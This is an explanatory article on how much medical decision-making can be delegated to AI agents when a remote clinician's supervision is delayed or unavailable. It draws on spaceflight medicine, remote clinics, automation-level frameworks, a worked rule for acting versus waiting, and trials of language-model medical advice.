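# Delegating medical tasks to AI agents when human supervision is delayed or unavailable

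## Medical care where no doctor can answer in time

Medical care in remote places usually depends on a link to a doctor elsewhere. A nurse in a village clinic phones the district hospital, a ship's officer calls a medical service on shore, and an astronaut talks to a flight surgeon (a physician specialising in aerospace medicine) in mission control. When the link is slow or fails, the people on site have to manage by themselves. Space agencies, armed forces and health services hope that artificial intelligence can provide some of the missing help. The software they have in mind ranges from programs that give advice to programs that diagnose or start treatment before any clinician has looked at the case. How much such software should do without a clinician depends largely on the task and on how long the patient can wait for a human answer.

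### Care on the International Space Station

The International Space Station is remote, but its link to the ground works very well. NASA gives each mission its own flight surgeon, who works in mission control, holds a private medical conference with each crew member every week and guides the crew through any medical problems (Russell, Burian and colleagues, 2023, *The value of a spaceflight clinical decision support system for earth-independent medical operations*). A biomedical engineer sits beside the surgeon and monitors data from the crew and the cabin. A much larger group of physicians, nurses and engineers supports them, because more than 100 medical conditions are relevant to spaceflight. The surgeon and a deputy are on call day and night and can bring in a specialist from any branch of medicine within minutes (Levin, Steller and colleagues, 2023, *Enabling Human Space Exploration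 Missions Through Progressively Earth Independent Medical Operations (EIMO)*).

One astronaut on the station serves as crew medical officer. The officer is occasionally a physician, but more often a non-physician with about 40 hours of medical training. That is enough training because the officer rarely has to decide anything alone, and because a docked spacecraft can bring a patient to a hospital on Earth in less than 24 hours. The station's equipment only has to keep the patient stable for that long, and the next cargo ship replaces used supplies.

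On the evening of 7 January 2026, the day before a planned spacewalk, the NASA astronaut Mike Fincke was eating dinner when he found that he could not speak. He felt no pain, and the episode lasted roughly 20 minutes, he told the Associated Press (Dunn 2026, *He suddenly couldn't speak in space*). His six crewmates gathered around him within seconds and called the flight surgeons. CNN's *An astronaut suddenly couldn't speak in space* reports that no physician was on board and that the crew examined him with the station's ultrasound machine, probably with guidance from the ground. In a statement that NASA (2026) published for him, Fincke credits his crewmates and the surgeons' guidance with stabilising him quickly.

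NASA then decided to bring him home early, along with the three others who had flown up with him, because doctors wanted medical imaging that the station does not have. Fincke said in his statement that this was "not an emergency", which is consistent with the crew landing on 15 January, eight days after the episode. The journey took about 10.5 hours from undocking to splashdown, according to Space.com's *SpaceX Crew-11 astronauts return to Earth after 1st-ever medical evacuation of ISS*. No health problem had ever cut a station mission short before. NASA's chief medical officer, James Polk, said that such an evacuation was statistically expected about once every three years, according to *Ιστορική εκκένωση από τον Διεθνή Διαστημικό Σταθμό*, from the Cypriot news site Philenews. One evacuation in 25 years is therefore well below the expected rate, and planners for longer missions should probably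 not count on so few. By late March doctors had ruled out a heart attack but still did not know the cause of the episode.

The crew needed to talk with people on the ground in real time and a way to get home. Very little in this sequence depended on medical skill in orbit. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said he did not think a doctor on board would have changed what happened, CNN reports.

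### What distance takes away

Both of those are lost on the way to Mars. Levin and colleagues put the two-way communication delay at up to 10 seconds for the Moon and up to 40 minutes for Mars. PYMNTS's *NASA and Google Test AI 'Space Doctor'*, an article about a digital medical assistant being tested for such missions, cites a NASA report that puts the delay at 3 to 14 seconds one way for the Moon and up to 22 minutes one way, or 44 minutes round trip, for Mars. The two sources roughly agree on Mars but not on the Moon, perhaps because light takes only about 1.3 seconds to cover the distance and most of the lag comes from the communication systems in between.

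With a lag of a few seconds, a doctor on Earth can still help with an urgent decision, though talking someone through a procedure becomes awkward. A lag of 44 minutes makes conversation impossible. If a surgeon took a history in the usual way, one question at a time, ten answers would take more than seven hours to collect. If Fincke had been near Mars at its farthest, he would have recovered before his crewmates' call reached Earth, and the first advice would have arrived more than 20 minutes after that. Levin and colleagues therefore want the crew and their equipment to predict the specialists' questions and send the answers with the first message. High-resolution images and video may also arrive too late to be medically useful because the data channels are narrow.

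Evacuation from the Moon may take as long as two weeks, and evacuation from a Mars mission is effectively impossible because it would take as long as the mission itself. Resupply becomes rare and then nearly impossible as missions travel farther. Many important drugs have a shelf life shorter than a trip to Mars, and radiation and humidity on board shorten it further. Adding a doctor to the crew helps only partly. Russell and colleagues point out that even two or three physicians would not cover the range of medical problems that could arise over several years, that every extra hour of medical training takes time from other training, and that the medical officer may fall ill.

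NASA calls care under these conditions Earth-independent medical operations, which Levin and colleagues define as "the transition of medical primacy from terrestrial to space-based assets". They describe a gradual shift in which teams on Earth keep the screening, planning and prevention, while the crew takes over more of the response to unexpected illness the farther it travels. The definition came out of a two-day meeting of 30 NASA-affiliated experts in June 2022, so it reflects expert opinion, and no crew has yet tried the approach on a long mission. It improves on a 2014 version of NASA's health standard, which sorted missions mainly by duration and set the same requirements for the Moon and Mars, including caregivers trained to physician level on any such mission longer than 210 days. Those requirements did not account for whether a patient could be home in two weeks or could not come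 home at all. In 2022 NASA replaced the fixed levels with a risk calculation for each mission, which estimates how often each illness will occur and the mass, volume and power needed to treat it.

### The same problem on Earth

Space is the extreme case, but several places on Earth share some of its features. The Earth entries in this table describe typical conditions, and individual places vary considerably.

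| Setting | Answer from a remote clinician | Time to a hospital | Skill on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | Live, almost continuous | Under 24 hours | Crew member with about 40 hours of training |
| Moon | Seconds of delay | Up to 2 weeks | Crew member with more training than on the station |
| Mars | Up to about 44 minutes for a reply, with blackouts | Not before the mission ends | Physician-level training likely |
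| Polar station in winter | Usually live, with gaps | Weeks to months | Often one doctor |
| Merchant ship in mid-ocean | Minutes | Hours to days | Officer with a short medical course |
| Prolonged battlefield care | Anything from live to none | Hours or days beyond the plan | Combat medic |
| Rural clinic | Depends on the network and on a free doctor | Often hours by road | Nurse or health worker |

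A polar station in winter is almost as cut off from evacuation as a lunar base, but its crew can usually phone a hospital and often includes a doctor. The weakness is that there is only one doctor, who may also need treatment. In 1961 Leonid Rogozov, the sole physician at the Soviet Antarctic station Novolazarevskaya, had to remove his own appendix while colleagues with no medical training passed him instruments and held a mirror.

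The military uses the term prolonged field care for treatment that continues past the time by which planners expected to evacuate the casualty. *Bridging the gap between military prolonged field care monitoring and exploration spaceflight* (Schlotman, Lehnhardt and colleagues, 2019) contrasts it with care in earlier wars, when helicopters and well-developed bases put surgeons within quick reach, and calls medicine in space its ultimate form. Both settings involve scarce supplies, overstretched medics and late evacuation, but their communication problems differ. Planners can calculate the signal delay to Mars years ahead, whereas a medic under fire may lose the radio to jamming, or have to keep it silent, without knowing for how long.

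A rural clinic may have a working phone but be unable to reach a doctor because none is free to answer. The effect on the patient is much the same as having no signal. The difference matters for planning, because a health service could in principle hire more doctors, and software that covers for their absence may ease some of the pressure to do so.

### Delayed supervision and no contact

Under delayed supervision, a remote clinician can respond only after a lag or at intervals. With no contact, nobody can respond for a period. The Artemis II crew, who flew around the Moon in April 2026, had no contact for about 40 minutes while the Moon was between them and Earth. A Mars crew would face much longer gaps. Roughly every two years, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and NASA stops sending commands to its Mars spacecraft for about two weeks. Equipment failure and solar weather can also break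 the link without warning.

Whether a delay matters depends on the time to harm, meaning how long a condition can go untreated before lasting damage or death becomes likely. A 44-minute wait for an answer is a nuisance for a patient with back pain, but in a cardiac arrest brain damage begins within minutes, so an answer that late is no more useful than none. With an infection that worsens over a day or two, the crew can start treatment, report, and adjust it when the answer comes. *Evidence Supporting the Management of Medical Conditions During Long-Duration Spaceflight* (Tran, Pollock and colleagues, 2021) sets out the criteria a Canadian team used to choose ten conditions for which crews would most need medical independence. The criteria included a critical treatment window and the frequency and bandwidth of communication, and the chosen conditions included stroke, sepsis and pulmonary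 embolism (a clot in the lung).

A predictable gap in contact is also easier to handle than a sudden one. Before a spacecraft passes behind the Moon, the surgeon can review the crew's open medical problems and agree with them on what they may do if a problem gets worse.

### What supervisors do, and how they already delegate

A supervising clinician authorises treatment beforehand, guides the caregiver during care, and reviews the case afterwards. Delay interferes only with the guidance, because a doctor in Houston can write instructions years before launch and study the records hours after the event, however far away the spacecraft is.

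Emergency medicine on the ground already works this way. In the United States, a physician known as a medical director writes the protocols that paramedics follow. The director or a colleague advises crews by radio when they need help and later reviews the records. Many protocols include standing orders, which are written authorisations to give a defined treatment when stated conditions are met. Under such an order, a paramedic who sees a severe allergic reaction injects adrenaline without calling anyone. For riskier steps the protocol may require a call first, but some American ambulance systems also list in advance which of those steps a paramedic may take if the radio fails.

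Standing orders are also common in ordinary clinics. In many countries, nurses vaccinate patients no doctor has seen, after checking their age, allergies and a few other points against a list.

The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 requires governments to give ships free medical advice by radio or satellite at any hour. It requires a doctor on board only when a ship carries 100 or more people on international voyages of more than three days. So on most cargo ships, an officer who has taken a short medical course examines the patient, describes the findings to a doctor on shore, and gives the drugs the doctor names from the ship's medicine chest. The doctor never sees the patient and depends entirely on what the officer notices and reports.

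All of these arrangements depend on a person at the patient's side who can tell whether the order's conditions are really met and will hesitate when something does not fit. Much of that judgement is not in the written order. Anyone who wants to give the same order to software has to write that judgement down or build it into the software some other way.

### From decision support to autonomous action

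Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, a paper on diagnostic software in sub-Saharan Africa, place medical AI on a spectrum. At one end, a reference tool returns information when a clinician asks for it. Next, decision support software recommends or warns, and a clinician interprets the output and stays responsible. Further along, staff may act on a system's output without checking it, often because they are too busy. At the far end, everyone treats the output as final. They call a system an autonomous diagnostic agent if it analyses a particular patient's data without needing a clinician's input at the time, produces a diagnosis, urgency rating or other output meant for action, and has no mandatory human review between that output and the action.

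Because the third condition includes the word "mandatory", a system still counts as autonomous if a doctor can choose to look at its results when there is time. Brown and Yamoah's example is software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania. It can run without an internet connection or a trained reader on site, so a patient may go on to further tests, or go home, before any clinician has seen the image. By the same reasoning, a flight surgeon who reads about a treatment 22 minutes after the crew has given it is reviewing it, not approving it.

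The terms "agent" and "autonomous" can mislead here. An AI agent, in the usual technical sense, is software that pursues a goal over several steps, gathering information and taking or directing actions as it goes. The X-ray reader acts autonomously but is not much of an agent, because it gives one output for one image. Software can also be an agent without treating patients autonomously, if it works through twenty steps but leaves every treatment for a person to accept. When NASA's researchers write about autonomous care, they usually mean that the crew is autonomous. Russell and colleagues define autonomous operation as clinical work without real-time support from mission control, and they propose decision-support software for it.

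Even decision support is less clear-cut in space than in a hospital. Software that waits for a crew member to press "accept" fits the ordinary definition, since a person must approve any action on the patient. But Brown and Yamoah exempt only systems in which a qualified clinician reviews every output and takes responsibility for it. An astronaut with 40 hours of training may have no basis for rejecting an output.

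*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by the human factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, gives a finer description. It splits the work into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. An invented case in Russell and colleagues shows how this might look on a spacecraft. Failing exercise equipment strikes a crew member in the chest. The software picks up a raised heart rate from sensors in the cabin (acquisition), ranks a bruise as the likeliest explanation but finds the chance of a heart problem still too high to dismiss (analysis), and recommends a blood test and a painkiller (decision). The medical officer draws the blood. When the patient becomes short of breath and an ultrasound scan suggests a collapsed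 lung, the software turns up the lights, notifies mission control and takes the patient off duty by itself. It leaves inserting a needle into the chest to the officer, telling them to wait for advice from Earth and offering a quick lesson on the procedure in the meantime.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also describe ten levels of automation for decisions and actions, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human. At the fifth level, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves. At the sixth, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, and at the seventh, it acts first and then informs the person. A communication delay can change a system's level even if its software stays the same. Suppose a system near Mars gives a surgeon on Earth ten minutes to veto an action. If the signal takes longer than that to reach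 Earth, the system acts before the surgeon sees the request, so a system designed for the sixth level operates at the seventh.

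## Deciding which tasks to hand over

If software near Mars may act before anyone on Earth can object, planners have to decide before departure which tasks it may perform. They have to consider each task separately, because the same program may be good at choosing an antibiotic and poor at recognising that a quiet patient is getting worse. They first list the likely conditions and split the care of each into thinking tasks and manual tasks. Then they establish what the on-site caregiver would achieve without the software, compare the time to harm with the communication delay, and ask whether anyone could notice a mistake and reverse it.

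### From conditions to tasks

NASA can take its list of conditions from the risk calculation it makes for each mission. According to Levin and colleagues, the database behind that calculation records how patients fare with and without treatment, and a computer model uses it to simulate thousands of missions. When NASA decides what to delegate, how much treatment helps matters at least as much as how common a condition is. Back pain is common but usually passes, so software can prevent little harm there, whereas a rare condition that kills untreated patients may deserve a lot of effort. The estimates for Mars are uncertain because nobody has flown such a mission. A rural clinic can make a cruder list from its own patient register.

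Sorting the list by urgency is difficult because doctors disagree about which conditions are urgent. Garcia-Gomez (2021), in *Basic principles and concept design of a real-time clinical decision support system*, asked three doctors with emergency experience to classify 100 conditions that NASA researchers had identified as threats to a mission. One doctor rated 23 of them as potentially life-threatening, while another rated 48 that way. Their counts of conditions that could not wait 15 minutes ranged from 31 to 42. All three agreed on eight conditions that strike suddenly, threaten life and need attention within 15 minutes: heart attack or angina, severe allergic reaction, chest injury, electric shock, seizures, cardiac arrest, shock from blood loss, and shock from nerve damage. Given this disagreement, planners should probably consult several doctors and treat a condition as urgent if any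 of them does.

The next step is to split the care of each condition into tasks. Russell and colleagues separate cognitive skills, which involve solving problems and making decisions, from procedural skills, such as inserting a breathing tube by following set steps. Software can do some of the cognitive work, but the caregiver must still do most of the procedures. Garcia-Gomez divides the cognitive work into telling similar diseases apart, finding the cause, predicting the course and planning treatment. In his table, four of the eight urgent conditions, including electric shock and severe allergic reaction, do not require the caregiver to tell similar diseases apart, presumably because the event or the signs make the problem obvious. A program that only diagnoses would therefore add little in those four, whereas all eight require a treatment plan.

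For example, if a crew member on the way to Mars develops pain in the lower right abdomen, the thinking tasks are to suspect appendicitis, rule out a kidney stone, judge whether the appendix has burst, and choose between antibiotics and surgery. The hand tasks are to press on the abdomen, draw blood, hold the ultrasound probe, set up a drip and, in the worst case, operate.

### What the caregiver would achieve alone

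To judge how much software would improve care, planners need to know how well the caregiver would do without it. Russell and colleagues measure this with a scope-of-practice scale. Level 0 is no medical training, level 1 is a basic emergency medical technician, level 2 is a paramedic, level 3 is a certified emergency nurse, level 4 is a medical school graduate in the first year of hospital work, and level 5 is an experienced senior physician. A crew gets separate scores for cognitive and procedural skill, and the model assumes that these scores limit which patients the crew can treat.

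The model simulated a 26-month reference mission. With cognitive and procedural skill both at level 1, roughly the training of the space station's medical officer, the mission had up to three deaths. Raising both to level 5, the physician level, reduced deaths by at least 34%. Cognitive skill affected outcomes more than procedural skill, and the risk fell substantially only when cognitive skill rose above level 3. If the true reduction is close to 34%, as many as two deaths would remain even with a physician-level crew, perhaps because skill cannot make up for missing equipment.

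The result is a reason to look for help with thinking tasks first, but it is not evidence that software provides that help, because the simulation compared crews of different skill and did not include a support system. Russell and colleagues assume that such a system would raise a crew's scores and therefore lower the risk. They call the analysis preliminary and state that its clinical and operational validity had not yet been peer reviewed. The paper is also unclear about the threshold. The text gives it as "above level 3, i.e., medical school graduate", which seems to put the graduate at level 3, but the table puts an emergency nurse at level 3 and the graduate at level 4. The phrase may mean the first level above 3. If it does not, a crew might need more than a new graduate's judgement before the risk falls much.

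In the appendicitis case, a medical officer at level 1 could describe the pain and give tablets, but probably could not interpret the scan or operate. Software might supply some of the missing judgement, but if it recommended surgery, nobody on board could operate. The value of good advice therefore depends on which manual tasks the crew can perform.

### Time to harm, and mistakes that can be reversed

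The 15-minute limit that the three doctors used is stricter than necessary near the Moon, but near Mars, where a reply can take 44 minutes, even a condition that can wait half an hour counts as urgent. Planners have to redo the comparison for their own communication delay and, on a spacecraft, for each stage of the journey. Levin and colleagues set a minimum requirement that the people on board can stabilise any anticipated condition until advice arrives. The tasks that stabilise a patient are therefore the first candidates for software, while longer-term decisions can more often go to the remote clinician. Appendicitis, for example, usually leaves hours, enough for several exchanges with Earth.

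Some of the remaining criteria come from outside medicine. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a conceptual framework from Google DeepMind, lists characteristics that should govern which tasks people hand to AI agents. Four are particularly relevant here: how serious a failure would be (criticality), how unclear the situation is (uncertainty), how easily someone can check the result (verifiability), and how far someone can undo the effects (reversibility). Under the framework, people should delegate a task only if someone can verify its outcome precisely. If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the person delegating it should keep splitting it until the pieces can be checked.

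The crew can check only some of an AI agent's medical decisions. They can check a drug dose against a printed table and an antibiotic against the patient's allergies, but they have no such check for a diagnosis of appendicitis. A scan may help, but sometimes the crew can find out only by operating or by watching the patient over the next day. When a decision can't be checked, the choice to hand it over has to depend more on whether it can be reversed. The crew cannot undo an operation, but they can stop an antibiotic after one dose if the surgeon disagrees. That dose will still have entered the patient's body and used up some of the ship's supply.

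For health care, Tomašev and colleagues want agents to receive permission only for the immediate task and, where appropriate, only after a human approves or a third party authorises it. During a blackout, the only person available to approve may be the caregiver who is using the software because they lack the necessary knowledge. The framework is more helpful for short tasks with low stakes and little uncertainty, which it exempts from elaborate safeguards. Finding where a drug is stored is one such task. Russell and colleagues call it simple and extremely valuable in a vehicle full of equipment, and a crew member who opens the wrong locker notices at once.

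### A rule for acting now or waiting

Many tasks will pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose the software has an answer ready, and the crew can either act on it now or send the case to a remote clinician and wait. A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let

- a_m be the probability that a choice made with the software is right,
- a_r be the same probability for the remote clinician,
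- L be the additional harm to the patient if the choice is wrong, and
- h(d) be the harm that comes from waiting for a delay d.

If the crew act now, the expected harm is (1 − a_m)L. If they wait, it is (1 − a_r)L + h(d), since the clinician may also be wrong and the patient suffers from the delay as well. Acting now is better when the first amount is smaller than the second, which simplifies to

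(a_r − a_m)L < h(d).

The left side is the extra harm expected from relying on the less accurate adviser, and the right side is the harm from waiting for the more accurate one.

The numbers in this example are invented. The remote clinician is right in 95% of cases and the software in 80%. A wrong choice raises the patient's risk of death by 20 percentage points, and each hour of waiting raises it by 0.5 points. Acting now on the software's choice therefore adds an expected 0.15 × 20 = 3 points of risk compared with the clinician's choice. Waiting adds the same risk after six hours, which is the break-even delay. A crew that expects a reply in 44 minutes should wait, because waiting adds less than 0.4 points, but a crew entering a two-week blackout should act on the software's choice.

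The answer moves a good deal when the assumptions change. Each row below changes only what it names.

| Change to the invented example | Extra harm expected from acting now | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 points | 6 hours |
| Software is right in only 65% of cases | 6 points | 12 hours |
| Poor images reduce the clinician's accuracy to 85% | 1 point | 2 hours |
| Each hour of waiting costs 10 points | 3 points | 18 minutes |
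| A wrong step costs only 2 points because the crew can reverse it | 0.3 points | 36 minutes |

The last row suggests a third option besides acting and waiting. When a reply takes 44 minutes, the crew should take the reversible step at once and leave the irreversible decision to the surgeon. In the appendicitis case, they would start antibiotics and ask Earth about surgery. If the reversible step also halves the rate at which the patient gets worse, the break-even delay for the remaining decision doubles to 12 hours.

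The rule leaves out a lot. Harm seldom grows evenly with time. An infection may do little for half a day and then become dangerous within an hour, so planners need to estimate the harm expected from the actual delay rather than use an hourly average. The accuracy figures are also averages over many patients, so limits on when a system may act have to take into account its confidence in the particular case.

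Computer scientists study the same choice under the name "learning to defer". *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyses a language model that answers questions or passes them to human experts who have a queue. The best policy passes a question on when the expected harm of a wrong answer exceeds the harm of asking, which includes the longer queue for later questions. For a rural clinic whose district doctor is busy, the harm of asking therefore includes the harm to other patients who then wait longer. The analysis assumes that experts are always right, which would lengthen the break-even delay in the invented example from six hours to eight. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) allows for experts who make mistakes. There, asking is worthwhile when it is expected to reduce the loss by more than the expert's fee, which is the same rule if the fee is the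 harm of waiting.

Saketos and colleagues also warn that their system's overconfidence can go undetected, because the system learns whether an answer was right only when an expert reviews it. If it overestimates its accuracy, it stops requesting reviews, and nobody discovers the error. They therefore use a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come in. They tested this on mathematics and medical question sets, not on patients, but a crew could make the same mistake if it stopped consulting Earth because the software had seemed reliable so far.

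### Which accuracy to use

The software's accuracy is the easiest of these quantities to get wrong, because developers usually measure it on cases already written in medical language. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) criticises this practice. Real patients often open with vague, misspelled or harmless-sounding messages and reveal the sign of danger only later in the conversation.

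*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain read medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants consulted one of three large language models (programs that generate text, such as the one behind ChatGPT), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly, but participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Participants also failed to pick out the right suggestion when a model made one.

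If planners use 94.9% in the invented example, the break-even delay shrinks to about two minutes, and the software seems fit to act in almost any situation. If they use 34.5%, the delay becomes about 24 hours. This is a rough use of the figures, since naming a relevant condition is not the same as choosing a treatment. The models were worse at choosing what to do, and picked the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases even when they worked alone. The experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, the rule should use the accuracy of the caregiver and the software together, measured with people like those who will be on site.

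The same caution applies to the remote clinician, who also depends on what the caregiver notices and sends. A planner who compares the software's real performance with that of a specialist in a well-equipped hospital will too often choose to wait for a clinician.

### When nobody can answer

A communications blackout with a known end is a long delay, so the rule still applies. If nobody knows when the link will return, or if the harm will be done long before it does, the remote clinician is no longer an option, and the comparison is between the caregiver using the system and the caregiver alone. The system's performance by itself matters only for tasks it can do without the caregiver.

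The limited evidence suggests that the result depends heavily on the caregiver. Bean and colleagues found that members of the public who used a language model were worse at naming a relevant condition than a control group without one, whose odds of success were 1.76 times higher. The two groups were about equally good at choosing what to do. Medical students, by contrast, diagnosed better with a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial of 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of answers, against 32.4% for those without. For a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were.

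The most likely explanation is that the students knew which findings to enter and could tell a plausible answer from a poor one. The cases and tasks also differed, so the comparison is rough. An astronaut with 40 hours of medical training probably falls somewhere between the two groups, and mission planners would have to test astronauts with that training to find out where.

Better answers may also fail to make patients healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics staffed by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. The trial randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without advice from a language model. Expert reviewers found that officers with the software recorded appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans more often. Treatment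 failed within 14 days in 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were lower with the software (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial does not establish a benefit. Nearly all patients in both groups did well, so there was little room for improvement. The effect, whether helpful or harmful, might be larger in a clinic with sicker patients.

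### Is any help better than none?

Supporters of medical AI often argue that these comparisons set the standard too high, since patients without a doctor would otherwise get nothing. *5 questions to ask of every digital health AI solution design*, an article on ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, points out that waiting for perfect tools also causes deaths. Another ICTworks article argues from the World Health Organization's ethical principles that there is a moral duty to deploy AI where care is scarce, provided that it strengthens people's abilities and does not replace them. The argument is most convincing where a service would not exist without the software. *Deus Sine Machina*, a commentary on endoscopy, gives the example of places where tissue results take weeks because there are so few pathologists. Software that identifies low-risk growths during the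 examination could make cancer screening feasible there.

But patients without a doctor usually have something else to rely on. The control group in the British experiment had search engines and common sense, and did at least as well as the people with AI. A ship's officer has a medical guide, and a nurse has standing orders and experience. Waiting can also be the right choice. A caregiver who does not know what is wrong will usually watch the patient, and many patients recover. Wrong advice can lead the caregiver to use a harmful drug or procedure when waiting would have been safe.

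A chatbot's advice can persuade someone not to seek care. Bean and colleagues describe two participants who sent very similar messages about the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known from the answer alone whether it was correct. Making the software sound less certain may not solve this. *But it sounded confident* studied how people respond to medical advice from a chatbot. Participants generally rated the chatbot as confident whether its wording was firm or tentative, and disclaimers had only a modest effect that varied between situations.

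Whether AI advice does more good than harm depends on how often right and wrong advice each change a decision. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment with dermatologists that measured both. In 1,384 decisions, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the dermatologist switched to the right answer in 139 of them. In another 569, the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist gave up the right answer in 82. The net gain was 57 correct decisions out of the 1,953 in which one of the two was wrong. Dermatologists who trusted the AI more would have followed more of its right advice, but also more of its wrong advice.

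Expertise gives people some protection against incorrect AI advice. According to *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, incorrect advice often lowered diagnostic performance, but experts were less likely to follow it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions with help from a model. The invitation had not mentioned that some of the model's answers were wrong. The physicians' accuracy rose overall, but some of them relied on wrong answers. A briefly trained crew member is probably at greater risk of being misled than a physician, so the argument that AI help is "better than nothing" is least reliable for people with little training, the group to which its supporters most often apply it.

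Another objection, already raised about rural clinics, is that software may ease the pressure to hire the missing clinicians. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in wealthy countries. *Building health systems capable of leveraging AI* criticises a "technology-first" approach that ignores health systems' material shortages. Think Global Health's *The ethics of AI driven health projects in Africa* warns against letting cuts in foreign aid drive the adoption of AI. Even ICTworks, which supports deployment, complains that the phrase "people are dying" is now used to justify expanding unproven tools.

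The software is too cheap to take much money from salaries. It cost about four US cents per patient in the Kenyan trial. The larger costs are for the equipment, infrastructure and staff it needs. *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa* lists digital X-ray equipment, reliable electricity, connectivity and specialist oversight among the requirements of AI tools, and recommends comparing the tools with proven low-technology measures such as text messages, which reach most people who own a phone. It is difficult to establish whether software delays the hiring of clinicians, because that requires knowing whom a government would have hired without it. A health service could limit the risk by tying the software to a staffing plan with dates and a budget, and by setting a minimum standard of reliability for every clinic. Tomašev and colleagues propose such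 a minimum for AI agents in general, because safety may otherwise become a luxury that poorer users go without.

Software could also replace a doctor on a spacecraft, because the agency chooses the crew before launch and cannot add a doctor on the way to Mars. If planners accept that software raises an ordinary crew member to physician level, they may give the physician's seat to a geologist. The only support for that decision in the NASA analysis is the assumption that the software works.

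## Preventing illness and adjusting long-term treatment

Whether the software works is easiest to test in prevention and long-term treatment, because most mistakes there take days or weeks to harm anyone. If software near Mars sets a crew member's dose of blood pressure medication slightly too low on Monday, a flight surgeon can correct it on Tuesday, and the patient probably won't notice.

Under the rule for acting or waiting, this is also a reason to leave such decisions to the surgeon, since waiting does so little harm. The argument for using software is that long-term care requires many small decisions. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, point out that clinics typically adjust a patient's insulin only at visits every three to six months, although effective treatment needs frequent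 changes. Software can change the dose every few days, and a clinician can review a week of changes in one sitting. This works as long as the clinician reviews the changes before they cause harm. A large insulin overdose can make a patient unconscious within hours, before a weekly review would catch it, so the software needs firm limits to guard against such errors.

### From sensor to action

Astronauts on the space station have occasional health checks, and little of the analysis happens on board. *Beyond Low Earth Orbit* (Scott, Antonsen and colleagues, 2021) summarises a NASA workshop that proposed a more continuous system for deep space, which would collect health data, predict problems and suggest what to do before anyone falls ill.

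Kidney stones are a good example. In weightlessness, bones lose calcium, which passes into the urine and can form stones. A sensor first measures an indicator of that risk, such as urine volume or calcium content. Scott and colleagues list toilets that analyse waste among the technologies worth adapting. The software then compares the reading with the crew member's own earlier values, or personal baseline, because a normal value for one person may be unusual for another. NASA already collects health data on astronauts from selection onwards, but the body changes in space. According to Schlotman and colleagues, the maximum rate at which astronauts can use oxygen during exercise may fall by about 17% early in a flight before gradually recovering. A healthy astronaut would look unwell for weeks when compared with a baseline from Earth, so the software needs a new baseline in flight.

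The software uses these comparisons to estimate a risk, such as the chance of a stone in the coming months, and issues an alert if the estimate passes a threshold. The recommended action might be to drink more water or change diet and exercise. Since this is easy and nearly harmless, the software can advise the crew member directly and the surgeon can review the advice later. However, the surgeon may not see the original data, which Russell and colleagues expect to stay on the spacecraft because the link to Earth has too little bandwidth. A surgeon who receives only the software's summary could easily miss a faulty sensor, so the crew should probably send a sample of raw readings as well.

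An alert also needs someone who can respond to it. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) discusses why earlier trials of home monitoring failed and attributes the success of TIM-HF2, a trial in patients with heart failure, largely to a telemedicine centre that operated day and night and whose clinicians could change patients' drugs. The paper presents Sentinel, an AI agent that sorts readings from home monitors by urgency. Unlike a simple alarm, which compares one number with a fixed limit, Sentinel chooses which parts of the patient's record to consult, such as medications, diagnoses or earlier visits. This context matters because a low blood pressure may be usual for one patient but a warning sign in another who has just started a new drug.

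### Measuring how close a patient is to collapse

Ordinary measurements may not show that a patient is getting worse. When someone bleeds, the heart beats faster and the blood vessels tighten, which keeps blood pressure close to normal until the body can no longer compensate. The compensatory reserve is an estimate of how much of the body's ability to compensate remains, from 100% at rest to 0% at collapse.

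US Army researchers developed it with healthy volunteers who lay with their lower bodies in a sealed chamber. Suction in the chamber draws blood towards the legs and imitates blood loss. Bedolla, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Comparison of Machine Learning-Enabled Devices for Measuring Compensatory Reserve Status*, give the value that the software learns to predict as

R(t) = 1 − P(t)/P_c,

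where P(t) is the suction at time t and P_c is the suction at which that person nearly faints. A volunteer who nearly faints at 80 mmHg has 50% left at 40 mmHg, while one who nearly faints at 60 mmHg has only 33% left.

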